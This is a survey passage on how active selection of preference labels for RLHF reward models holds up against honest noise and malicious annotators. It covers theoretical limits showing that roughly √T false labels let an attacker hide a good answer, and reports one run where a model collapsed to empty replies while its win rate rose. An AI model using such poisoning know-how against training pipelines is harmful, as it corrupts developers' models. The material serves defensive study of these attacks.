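He et al. prove a limit on algorithms that don't know the total corruption C in advance. If such an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most R whatever the true scores are, an attacker can make its regret grow in proportion to T with C of order R/d. For the best algorithms, R is about d√T, so no algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data is safe once C reaches about √T.

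The proof uses two worlds, each with d options and no random noise. In the first world, option 1 has reward 1/4 and every other option has reward 1/8. An algorithm with low regret can't choose the poor options in many rounds, so it must choose at least one of them, say option 2, very rarely.

In the second world, option 2 has a true reward of 3/8 and is the best option. Each time the learner picks it, the attacker lowers the reported reward to 1/8. The learner sees exactly what it would see in the first world, so it again rarely picks option 2 and loses 1/8 in almost every round. The attacker needs very little corruption, because it only changes rewards when the learner picks option 2.

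A good algorithm soon stops testing options that look bad, so it costs little to keep a good option looking bad.

He et al. prove this for numeric rewards. Di et al. apply it to duels without proving a separate version, which seems reasonable because the argument relies on what the learner stops testing, not on the form of the feedback. The table shows what √T means for projects of different sizes, ignoring constants.

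| Labels (T) | False labels at the limit (√T) | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Larger projects tolerate a smaller share of malicious labels. If a constant share β of the labels is malicious, C exceeds √T once the project has more than 1/β² labels. With a 2% share, that happens after 2,500 labels.

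An algorithm can tolerate more false labels than the limit allows if it accepts more regret on clean data. For instance, if its clean regret is d × T^0.75, it can tolerate about T^0.75 false labels. At T = 10,000 that is 1,000 labels, or 10%, but the clean regret is ten times higher than the best possible. Random sampling is the extreme case, with regret already proportional to T, so the theorem adds nothing. Because it keeps testing every option equally often, an attacker who wants to hide a good option has to keep supplying false labels for as long as the project lasts.

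### Guessing how many lies to expect

In practice, the developer sets a tolerance, C̄, and RCDB uses it in place of C. If the attacker stays within the tolerance, regret is at most about d√T + dC̄. Here are the figures for 10,000 rounds and 10 features, again without constants:

| Tolerance | Share of labels | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 500 | 5% | 6,000 |
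| 1,000 | 10% | 11,000 |

The bound depends on the tolerance, which is the number of false labels the developer prepares for, and not on how many actually occur. A developer who prepares for 1,000 false labels and gets none has the same guarantee as one who gets all 1,000. A tolerance of √T seems like the natural choice because it only doubles the clean bound.

If the attacker exceeds the tolerance, the only remaining guarantee is the trivial bound of 2T, or 20,000 here, which holds for any learner however badly it picks. Performance may not collapse right away. At twice the tolerance, the false labels can move the model twice as far as the algorithm allowed for. But He and colleagues prove that in some cases an algorithm tuned for clean data fails completely at some constant multiple of √T.

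Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, tested this kind of protection in simulations with 6,000 rounds and a reward that depends on two features. Their setting is a version of RLHF in which the learner compares each new output with one fixed reference. They ran three methods:

- one with RCDB-style weights
- one that allows for false labels by widening its confidence intervals, without any weights
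- one that ignores the possibility of attack

With 20 false labels, average regret across four kinds of attack was about 2,600 to 2,700 for the weighted method and about 5,400 to 5,500 for the unweighted method. The weights beat wider intervals in all ten trials.

The method that ignored attacks sometimes had lower regret than either of the other two. Its narrower intervals led it to explore less, and the attacks hadn't yet raised its regret enough to offset that. But its intervals were wrong, which a developer watching only the regret wouldn't have noticed. When the learner knew how its actions led to outcomes, the intervals contained the true scores in 80% of trials with 60 false labels and in none with 80. This is consistent with the √T limit, since √6,000 is about 77, although constants could easily have moved the threshold.

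Ni and Lai's learner also has a stricter goal than usual, because it tries to improve its worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%, instead of its average. In their theorem, focusing on the worst 20% multiplies the clean term by about 2.2 and the corruption term by 5. False labels are therefore a bigger concern for a developer who cares mostly about rare bad answers.

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) also claims to need no tolerance. Its algorithm, for numeric rewards, has regret that grows more slowly than T even when the learner doesn't know the total corruption. The attacker also sees the learner's choice, so He and colleagues' theorem should still apply. If it does, the claim can hold only while corruption stays below a limit that depends on the algorithm's clean regret. The paper also improves how rewards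 with extreme random values are handled, but this doesn't matter for preference labels, which take only two values.

### When the attacker has to commit first

The bounds look much better when the learner chooses from a fixed list of K answers. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, prove that corruption then adds only 2C to the regret, however large K is, and their algorithm doesn't need to know C. An earlier algorithm's corruption term was of order K²C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest margin by which the best answer beats another. With 10 answers, a margin of 0.1 and C = 100, K²C/Δ is 100,000, while 2C is 200.

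This result is compatible with the √T limit because the two count corruption differently. Saha and Gaillard's C covers every comparison between the best answer and another one, including comparisons the learner didn't ask for. To hide a good answer, the attacker has to falsify its comparisons in every round, so C grows in proportion to T. Under He and colleagues' count, the total grows only when the learner picks that answer.

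The right count depends on what the attacker sees. Saha and Gaillard's count suits an attacker who must commit before the learner picks a pair. Human annotators see the question before they answer, so Di and colleagues' count is usually safer when they supply the labels.

### Regret is not the same as accuracy

Most developers who buy preference labels don't care about regret. Paid annotators aren't harmed by reading two bad answers, and the developer mainly wants an accurate reward model at the end.

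Low regret doesn't guarantee an accurate reward model. A learner that minimizes regret ends up comparing mostly good answers with each other. It learns which answer is best but may score bad answers inaccurately, and a language model will produce some bad answers during training. Random sampling has about the worst possible regret, yet it can give a good reward model. The √T limit therefore applies to a chatbot that learns from its own users, but it doesn't show that active selection is unsafe for building a reward model.

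As part of their proof, Di and colleagues show that the error in any pair's estimated score gap is at most about √d × u, provided the false labels stay within the tolerance. This step does not use their rule for choosing pairs, so it should also hold for labels that the developer collected at random, as long as the fitting uses the same weights.

This leads to a rough guarantee for data collected without active selection. If the labels cover all the features evenly, the error in a score gap is at most about

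d/√n + dC̄/n

leaving out κ and constants. With 10 features, 10,000 labels and a tolerance of 100, each term is 0.1. Past that point the error grows steadily with the tolerance, so √n is no longer a cliff. With a constant malicious share of 2%, and a tolerance to match, the second term stays at 0.2 however many labels the developer buys.

Ni and Lai mention a separate literature on learning from corrupted preference data but say it doesn't address regret. The direct guarantees for random sampling covered earlier concern which answer wins, not the score gap.

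### Optimal design buys protection with more labels

Random sampling doesn't cover the features evenly if some topics are rare. A rare topic gets few labels, so each label has a large effect on the model's predictions for that topic.

A label's leverage is how far the model's prediction for an item moves when its label changes by one unit. In an ordinary linear model with d features and n labels, the leverages always add up to d, so the average is d/n. This is true for any method of choosing which items to label, but some methods leave a few labels with far more leverage than the average.

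G-optimal design minimizes the largest leverage in the pool. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the smallest achievable maximum is d/n. One false label can then move any prediction by at most about d/n, and C false labels can move it by at most about dC/n.

Suppose a developer buys 300 labels for a pool that, like the earlier ten-pair table, is 60% cooking, 30% medicine and 10% tax. Each topic has its own feature, and for simplicity the answers in every pair differ by the same amount. An attacker flips 10 labels, all on one topic. The last two columns show how far this moves that topic's average label.

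| Topic attacked | Labels, random sampling | Labels, optimal design | Shift, random sampling | Shift, optimal design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 180 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Medicine | 90 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Tax | 30 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Optimal design cuts the worst case from 0.33 to 0.10 but makes cooking slightly easier to attack. Stratified sampling with equal quotas would do the same here, and it is much simpler to explain and run. Optimal design is more useful when features overlap and there are no obvious groups to set quotas for.

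Uncertainty sampling has no such cap. In the ten-pair example, it used every label on cooking, so any earlier labels on medicine and tax would have kept all their influence.

RCDB and optimal design both limit the influence of any single label. RCDB discounts a label that has too much influence, after the developer has paid for it. With optimal design, the developer buys enough similar labels that no single one has much influence.

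He and colleagues describe an earlier bandit algorithm that uses G-optimal design for this purpose. It works in phases, and a phase needs on the order of C² labels to keep the total effect of the corruption small, or about 10,000 labels for C = 100. When C is unknown, the algorithm's regret also includes a C² term. It needs a fixed, finite list of options, so it can't handle prompts that change from round to round. This matters less to someone labelling a fixed pool of pairs, who already has such a list.

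The protection helps against an attacker who has a fixed number of false labels to use on one topic, but not against a constant share of malicious labels spread at random, because that share is the same in every topic under either method. It may not help much if malicious annotators can choose their tasks, because a developer who buys more tax labels also gives them more tax questions to answer.

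The d/n cap also assumes a linear model. In the Bradley-Terry model, the cap becomes d/(κn), which is 4d/n if every pair is evenly matched and about 11d/n if some pairs are as lopsided as 90–10. Optimal design often favours lopsided pairs, so a developer who wants the protection should include the Bradley-Terry slopes when calculating the design. The slopes can be estimated using rough scores from a small random sample, and the developer should be careful about who labels that sample.

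## Experiments with honest labels: how much active selection saves

To measure the saving factor g, researchers train one model on actively selected labels and another on randomly sampled ones, then count how many labels each needs to reach the same score. Many papers report scores only at a fixed label budget, so they show which method scored higher but not how many labels it saved. All the labels in this section are honest, though most come from reward models or large language models instead of people.

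### Human labels on Reddit summaries

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas et al., 2024) used a pool of 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, all previously labeled by people, and revealed each label only after the learner chose that pair. It scored each fitted model by the probability the model gave to human choices left out of its training data.

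They started from an older rule, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Several small networks, trained separately on top of one frozen language model, each predict the chance that the first answer in a pair wins. BALD takes the entropy of their average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions. Entropy measures unpredictability and peaks at 0.69 for an even split. If one network predicts 0.9 and another 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36. If both predict 0.5, the score is zero. So BALD skips a pair that every network rates as a near-tie, while uncertainty sampling would pick it first.

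On the Reddit data, BALD did no better than random sampling. Melo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy within batches. Developers buy labels in batches, but BALD scores each pair separately, and the top-scoring pairs tend to resemble each other. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct.

Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts that the language model represents as unlike those already chosen. With the bonus, nearly every batch contained only distinct prompts. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same score, so g was 1.5. On 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text the learner never trained on, it needed 68% fewer, so g was 3.1. With a language model of 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the Reddit saving was nearly the same, at 31% to 32%.

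A 33% saving is worth about $4,300 to a developer who would otherwise buy 10,000 labels at $1.30 each. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. That would place the earlier cap of 1/R\* somewhere between 2.5 and 7, well above the Reddit result.

The bonus depends only on the prompts, so a malicious annotator can't influence that half of the rule. But if the language model scatters nonsensical prompts widely in its representation, BAL-PM may waste labels on them.

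### Which rules do well early and which late

Zhao and Jun compared their rule with five others on Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. A small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, turned each answer into a list of features, and the learner fitted only a linear reward model to those features. It requested labels in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

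D-optimal design did well early but then struggled to improve. Uncertainty sampling lagged at the start and eventually almost matched Zhao and Jun's rule, which led throughout. They explain that D-optimal design makes no use of the labels it collects, while uncertainty sampling does. (The version of D-optimal design they define does use the labels to estimate the Bradley-Terry slopes, so the labels have some effect on its choices.)

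Their rule combines the two behaviours because it scores a pair by the width of its confidence interval minus the size of its estimated score gap. Here is how two pairs might score under it:

| Stage | Pair | Width | Estimated gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | X | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Early | Y | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Late | X | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Late | Y | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Early on, the widths are large and determine the choice, much as in optimal design. Once the widths have shrunk, the gaps determine it and the rule selects near-ties, much as uncertainty sampling does. This fits the earlier point that near-tie exposure grows as labelling continues.

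Zhao and Jun also used the fitted reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Their rule beat every alternative at three budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero. They don't state how many labels their rule saves.

Uncertainty sampling did far worse on their synthetic data. They built 60 easy pairs with wide margins and 40 near-ties that all depended on the same hidden feature. Uncertainty sampling spent its labels on the near-ties and left many easy pairs poorly estimated, even after 20,000 labels. They scored each method by how many pairs had a confidently known winner. Their rule pursues that goal, so the test favours it. Still, uncertainty sampling failed in the way suggested by the ten-pair example, where every label went to cooking.

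### Random sampling holds its own in online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh and colleagues, is the most thorough test of active selection against random sampling. It uses online direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. In the online version, the current model generates the answers, so the pool of pairs changes during training.

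They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, using 10,000 examples for each task. The labels came from three reward models of varying quality and from three versions of GPT-5. They scored each trained model by its win rate, which is how often the judge preferred its answers to those of the starting model. They also tracked its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged its general abilities.

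Across the 27 combinations of task, model and judge in their results, random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between the three runs behind each average. With GPT-5 models as annotator and judge, random sampling won all six comparisons:

| Task | Model | Annotator and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
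|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.490 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 0.534 | 0.491 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 0.855 | 0.785 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.664 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 0.685 | 0.651 |

A win rate of 0.5 means that the judge detected no improvement from training. On the instruction task, the model was about as good after training with active selection as before, while random sampling improved it slightly.

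Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random sampling. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, and they are surely right for labels that cost a cent or two. It matters less for human labels. Even if the hardware cost $10 an hour, the additional 172 seconds would cost about 50 cents, so a rule that saved one $1.30 label per cycle would pay for itself.

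#### The stabilising effect

Active selection seemed to help one fragile model. Training Gemma-2B for harmlessness with random sampling lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points under one reward model and 12.4 under another. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The random-sampling runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points under the first reward model, about what one collapsed run out of three would produce.

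Some of these collapses were complete. Under one reward model, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing, with empty replies to all 16 test prompts after 500 training steps. Its win rate meanwhile rose above 0.70, so a developer watching only the win rate would have thought training was going well.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, though they don't recommend it as a default. In their full results, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations under random sampling and in three under active selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B learning to follow instructions, random sampling caused no damage. With only three runs per combination, this difference is weak evidence that active selection has a stabilising effect.

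#### Why random sampling did so well, and how far the result goes

Oh and colleagues' explanation is that modern language models get most of the abilities they need from pretraining, so preference training mainly adjusts their style. The current model's own answers are then good training data, and training on a random pair of them helps nearly as much as training on a carefully chosen pair. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

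The experiment tests only one selection rule, which favours pairs with large predicted score gaps, so it provides little evidence about uncertainty sampling or optimal design. The models are small, and Oh and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would behave the same way. The experiment used no human labels, and the same judge usually supplied both the training labels and the final score.

### Tenfold and thousandfold claims

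Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, claim much larger savings. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the result of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They expect the gain to reach 1,000-fold at 1 million labels. That figure is an extrapolation, since it compares 1 million labels under their method with 1 billion under ordinary RLHF, and their baseline used only 200,000.

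The tenfold figure doesn't measure active selection alone. They built four algorithms, which add improvements step by step:

- Offline RLHF collects every label on answers from the starting model, fits a reward model, and only then trains the language model.
- Periodic RLHF repeats that process every 25,600 labels, each time collecting new labels on answers from the improved model.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels. It generates sixteen answers to each prompt and compares two of them at random.
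- Information-directed exploration also tracks how unsure the reward model is, and uses that to choose which answers to compare.

The tenfold gain compares the last algorithm with the first. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of active selection, since online RLHF already has fresh answers, frequent updates and a small adjustment to the training signal that stops performance from collapsing. If those features help at all, the g for selection must be below the full gain. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

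Their algorithm also takes prompts in random order and chooses only the answers, which limits how far it can concentrate labels on one topic.

These experiments simulated the annotator with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human choices. The simulator computes a preference probability for each pair and samples a label from it, so its labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Real annotators' noise may not fit that model. The same simulator also produced the final scores.

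If the tenfold gain holds for people, a developer would avoid 180,000 labels, or $234,000 at $1.30 each.

A second tenfold result comes from choosing prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generate several answers to a prompt and use an existing reward model to predict the probability that one answer beats the other in every pair. They then average the squared distances of these probabilities from 0.5 and call the result preference variance. If every prediction is 0.55 or 0.45, the variance is 0.0025, and if every one is 0.9 or 0.1, it is 0.16. A question like "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because the answers are nearly interchangeable. A request for help with hacking scores high because the model may refuse or comply.

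One paper proves that a prompt's influence on the model during DPO training is at most proportional to the cube root of the prompt's variance, so the model can't learn much from low-variance prompts. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in the UltraFeedback dataset gave better results than training on all of them.

This result doesn't imply that g is 10. The whole dataset did worse than the selected tenth, so more labels evidently weren't helping, and a random tenth might have done nearly as well as the full set. In other experiments, Guo and colleagues found that high-variance prompts beat randomly chosen ones, which supports some saving but doesn't establish its size. The method also needs an initial reward model, and the labels used to train that model cost money.

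### Letting the model label the easy cases

Some recent methods save labels by having a model supply some of them itself. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reasoning problems with checkable answers. Its method has the language model answer each question eight times. Where most attempts agree, CoAct treats the majority answer as the better one in a pair and trains on that pair without requesting a label. It requests labels for the questions with the least agreement, and for some high-agreement questions that look unlike those the model is known to get right. GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, supplied these labels.

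Each of the four rounds used 300 bought labels. Xu and colleagues also tested simpler selection rules, including one that combines uncertainty about the winner with variation in the model's answers. Their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of g. The table shows how many labels two of the methods needed to match random sampling with 1,200.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, random sampling with 1,200 labels | Labels needed, combined rule | Labels needed, CoAct |
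|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K (school maths) | 34.6% | 900 | 600 |
| Llama3-8B | MATH (competition maths) | 12.1% | 1,200 | 900 |
| Llama3-8B | WebInstruct (physics) | 9.6% | 300 | 300 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 93.6% | 900 | 600 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 70.9% | 900 | 300 |
| Qwen3-4B | WebInstruct | 44.1% | 600 | 300 |

For the combined rule, g ranges from 1 to 4 and is most often 1.3, while for CoAct it ranges from 1.3 to 4. These estimates are crude because the label counts increase in steps of 300 and the accuracy figures have no error bars. On MATH with Qwen3-4B, for instance, the combined rule passed random sampling's final score at 900 labels but fell below it again at 1,200.

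Much of CoAct's advantage over random sampling comes from the free labels. Xu and colleagues also tested CoAct with only the bought labels. On GSM8K with Llama3-8B, random sampling scored 34.6%, this version scored 36.4%, and the full method scored 43.6%. Better choice of labels therefore explains about a fifth of the gain on GSM8K, about three fifths on WebInstruct, and none on MATH.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) does something similar for general chatbot training. It generates 20 answers per prompt and has an ensemble of reward models vote for the best one. The annotator labels the prompts on which the votes are split, and the ensemble labels the rest. AERO also avoids buying labels on near-ties by discarding any pair whose average entropy across the ensemble exceeds 0.6, which happens when the predicted chances lie between about 0.29 and 0.71.

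With two small models and up to 30,000 labels from the annotator, AERO had a higher win rate than three other online methods. It beat ordinary online DPO by a wide margin and SEA, the closest earlier method, by a smaller one. The annotator was again a reward model, which also judged the results. In this comparison, Singhal and colleagues don't separate the effect of selection from that of the labels AERO got without the annotator.

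The ensemble is never trained on its own labels, because that would reinforce its mistakes. But a malicious annotator's false label would still affect more than its own pair, because the ensemble trained on it goes on to label other prompts.

### Why the studies disagree

The strength of the starting model explains part of the difference. The methods that Xu and colleagues compared ended 9 points apart with Llama3-8B on GSM8K, but only 1.3 points apart with Qwen3-4B, which scored 88% before any preference training. A strong model has little left to learn on an easy benchmark, so the choice of labels hardly matters.

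But in Melo and colleagues' experiments, the saving stayed the same as the language model grew from 7 to 140 billion parameters. They scored a preference model, and a capable language model doesn't automatically know which summaries people prefer. Oh and colleagues scored the final language model, which better-chosen labels can improve only through a full round of training. A developer who mainly wants an accurate reward model can probably expect more from active selection than one who cares only about the finished chatbot, though no study here measures both on the same labels.

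The saving also depends on the pool. Melo and colleagues' pool contained each prompt about six or seven times on average, so random sampling wasted labels on repeats. A developer who removed duplicates first might get part of the saving without active selection. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers, so random sampling gets fresh material anyway.

Whether active selection helped did not clearly depend on the label budget. Xu and colleagues found gains with a few hundred labels and Asghari and colleagues with tens of thousands, while Oh and colleagues found none with about 10,000. Zhao and Jun's own selection rule performed best at every budget in their results, and only the ranking of the other rules changed.

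The rules also differ more than their names suggest. Oh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both credit a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues for their rules, but Oh and colleagues select pairs with large predicted gaps, while Xu and colleagues select pairs on which the model has low confidence. Like Oh and colleagues' rule, AERO and preference variance tend to avoid near-ties, with reported gains for both. So a developer can save on labels without buying them for near-ties, where the fewest liars can change the result.

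### Saving factors by study

The Reddit result is the closest match for a developer who pays people for labels and fits a reward model, and a g of about 1.5 is a sensible starting assumption. A value near 3 is reasonable if the model has to work on material unlike the pool. The larger numbers in the table include other improvements or use a different baseline.

| Study | Source of labels | What the study scored | Baseline | Saving factor g |
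|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues, BALD on Reddit | People | Preference model | Random sampling | About 1 |
| Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM on Reddit | People | Preference model | Random sampling | 1.5 |
| Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM on news | People | Preference model on unfamiliar text | Random sampling | 3.1 |
| Zhao and Jun, own rule | People | Reward model | Random sampling | Above 1, size not stated |
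| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | Final language model | Random sampling | No consistent saving |
| Xu and colleagues, combined rule | GPT-5 with correct answers | Final language model | Random sampling | 1 to 4, most often 1.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, CoAct | GPT-5 with correct answers | Final language model | Random sampling | 1.3 to 4, including free labels |
| Singhal and colleagues | Reward model | Final language model | Online DPO | Above 1, including free labels |
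| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated annotator | Final language model | Offline RLHF | Over 10 for the whole algorithm |
| Guo and colleagues | Existing dataset | Final language model | The full dataset | 10, but not against random sampling |

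## Experiments with wrong labels: active against random sampling

Wrong labels can reduce the savings from active selection in two ways. An active learner may collect more of them, because it favours hard items and people make more mistakes on those. Each wrong label may also do more harm, because an active learner requests labels where they have the most influence on the model. Uy calls the first effect exposure and the second location.

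Suppose 10% of the labels in a large pool are wrong and a developer buys 100. Random sampling gets about 10 wrong labels. If uncertainty sampling gets 20, the extra 10 are the effect of exposure. If 20 wrong labels on hard items do more damage than 20 scattered at random, the extra damage is the effect of location. A developer can reduce exposure by asking several people about each hard item, but harm from location would mean the selection rule itself is the problem.

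Malicious annotators can put active selection at a disadvantage through either the share of false labels or where those labels fall. If 5% of annotators lie about every comparison they see, 5% of the labels are false under both methods, so only where the false labels fall can put active selection at a disadvantage. If they lie only on close calls, which make up a fifth of the pool, random sampling gets 1% false labels, while a rule that selects only close calls gets 5%.

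### Random errors on three classification tasks

Uy, an independent researcher working alone, designed an experiment to separate the two effects. It uses classification tasks and not preferences, but the model is a logistic regression, which is also what a linear reward model becomes under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Each run went as follows:

1. Set aside a fifth of the items as a test set with correct labels. The rest form the pool.
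2. Start with 20 correct labels from the pool.
3. Buy five labels at a time, either at random or by uncertainty sampling, and refit the model after each batch.
4. Stop at 120 labels.

Uy repeated the comparison of active and random sampling 100 times for each dataset and condition. In each repetition, both methods had the same pool, the same starting labels and the same wrong labels in the pool, so they differed only in which items they chose.

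Uy varied the share of wrong labels in the pool from 0 to 30% and distributed them in two ways. With uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. With hard-item noise, the average chance is the same, but harder items are more likely to be mislabeled. To measure difficulty, Uy trained a separate random forest on correct labels and checked how close its prediction for each item was to 50–50. For example, if the average difficulty is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the noise rate is 10%, the label is wrong about 42% of the time for an item the forest predicts at 50–50 and 2% of the time for one it predicts with certainty.

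The table shows uncertainty sampling's lead over random sampling in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on the two classes. The lead is averaged over all budgets from 20 to 120 labels.

| Task | Items | Lead with correct labels | Lead under hard-item noise, compared with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a breast tumour malignant? | 569 | 1.77 points | Smaller by 0.84 to 1.26 points at noise rates of 2.5% to 20% |
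| Is a banknote genuine? | 1,372 | 1.45 points | No clear difference |
| Is a telescope signal a gamma ray? (MAGIC) | 19,020 | 1.09 points | No clear difference |

On average, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on all three tasks, under both kinds of noise, at every noise rate up to 30%. Hard-item noise was clearly worse for uncertainty sampling than uniform noise only on the tumour data, where the difference was 47% to 71% of its lead with correct labels.

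Uncertainty sampling did worse at some points than its average suggests. On the tumour data with 30% hard-item noise, it was ahead of random sampling at 13 of the 20 checkpoints and finished 0.24 points behind, although the uncertainty interval runs from 1.33 points behind to 0.91 ahead. On the banknote data, it was ahead at every checkpoint in every condition.

The lead also depends on the number of labels. Uy extended the tumour experiment to 400 correct labels and found that the lead peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.27 points by the end. Some of that decline was inevitable, because the pool holds only about 455 items and both methods have labelled most of them by then. The early peak is awkward for a developer who worries about attackers, because an attacker with a fixed number of false labels controls the largest share when there are few labels.

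#### Does each wrong label do more harm?

To test whether wrong labels do more harm on hard items, Uy first measured the average share of wrong labels that uncertainty sampling collected under hard-item noise, then reran it with uniform noise at a rate that produced about the same share. If wrong labels on hard items did extra harm, the model would have been less accurate after 120 labels in the hard-item runs than in the uniform-noise runs.

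No such harm showed up after correction for the number of tests. The banknote results were about equal, and the tumour data showed only weak signs of harm at the two lowest noise rates. On MAGIC, errors on hard items did significantly less harm than scattered ones, by 1.4 points at 10% noise and 1.9 points at 15%. Uy doesn't know why, and warns that these results don't prove that location never matters.

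The test also doesn't show whether a wrong label harms uncertainty sampling more than it harms random sampling, which is the comparison that the amplification factor a requires. Uncertainty sampling chose the items in both sets of runs, so most of the wrong labels it received probably lay near its own decision boundary in both. The runs differ in whether the errors cluster on items that the random forest found hard.

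Uniform noise provides better evidence on whether each wrong label hurts uncertainty sampling more than random sampling, because both methods then receive about the same share of wrong labels. Uncertainty sampling still did better on average when 30% of the pool's labels were wrong, so any extra harm per wrong label was too small to cancel the benefit of choosing items well.

#### How random error differs from an attack

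The noise in this experiment is milder than an attack. Uy capped the chance of a wrong label at 45%, so repeated labels on any item would favour the correct answer. A malicious minority, however, can reverse the majority on a near-tie pair, as the near-tie calculation showed, and further labels then make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

The 20 starting labels were also always correct, so Uy's experiment couldn't include a burst of false labels at the beginning, which was the most damaging attack in the proofs about RobustCAL.

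Honest preference labels are also much noisier. At the levels of annotator agreement that Melo and colleagues describe, very roughly 15% to 40% of honest labels go against the majority, so even without malicious labels, the data resemble the noisy half of Uy's range. Uy's results are therefore encouraging about careless annotators but give little reassurance about organized malicious ones.

### A better boundary but a worse ranking

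On MAGIC, the better method depended on the measure. With 120 correct labels, uncertainty sampling was 1.12 points ahead of random sampling on balanced accuracy but 2.21 points behind on average precision, which measures how well a model ranks gamma rays above background. When only 10% of background signals could be wrongly accepted, the model trained by uncertainty sampling detected a share of gamma rays that was 9.23 points lower.

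A likely explanation is that uncertainty sampling locates the boundary but collects few labels far from it, so the model's scores for clear cases are less reliable. This part of Uy's experiment had no wrong labels, so a developer could have this problem even with honest annotators.

Uncertainty sampling showed a similar weakness in another small simulation, reported in *Improve Cost Efficiency of Active Learning over Noisy Dataset* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2024). The simulation used artificial data with four features. It began with 10 labels and added 40 from a pool of 1,000. Models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Uncertainty sampling had a lower average AUC than random sampling when the classes overlapped heavily, and the two were about level when the classes were well separated.

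Chong and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty sampling choosing more items from the overlap as the model improves. Early on, the model is unsure about many items that turn out to be easy. Later, it is mostly unsure about items that no model could classify, and labelling more of them adds mostly noise. Their own rule still favours uncertain items but draws from a wider range of predictions, and it matched random sampling on the overlapping data.

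A reward model is mainly used to rank answers, so these ranking measures probably matter more for preference learning than balanced accuracy. Near-tie pairs also correspond to Chong and colleagues' overlapping classes. A developer who wants to use uncertainty sampling on closely matched answers should therefore check the scores of lopsided pairs as well as how often the model picks the right winner.

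### Noisy comparisons of sushi and GIFs

Maystre and Grossglauser (2017), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, used comparisons to rank a list of items, so their model stores one score per item and uses no features. They measured error by displacement, the number of places each item is from its true rank, summed over all items.

They varied the noise by moving the items' scores closer together. In their least noisy simulation, neighbouring items are about 1.0 apart on average, and the better one wins 73% of comparisons. In the noisiest, the gap is about 0.1 and the better one wins 52%. Active selection beat random sampling throughout, but by more when there was less noise. In the proofs about classification, the saving also shrinks as noise grows, and is capped at about 1/R\*.

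They also tested active selection on 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, which covered 100 kinds and were split into 225,000 comparisons. Whenever a learner chose a pair, it received one of the answers that people had actually given. Active selection did noticeably better than random sampling overall, but uncertainty sampling got worse as it collected more labels, because it used more and more of them on a small set of pairs that were hard to separate.

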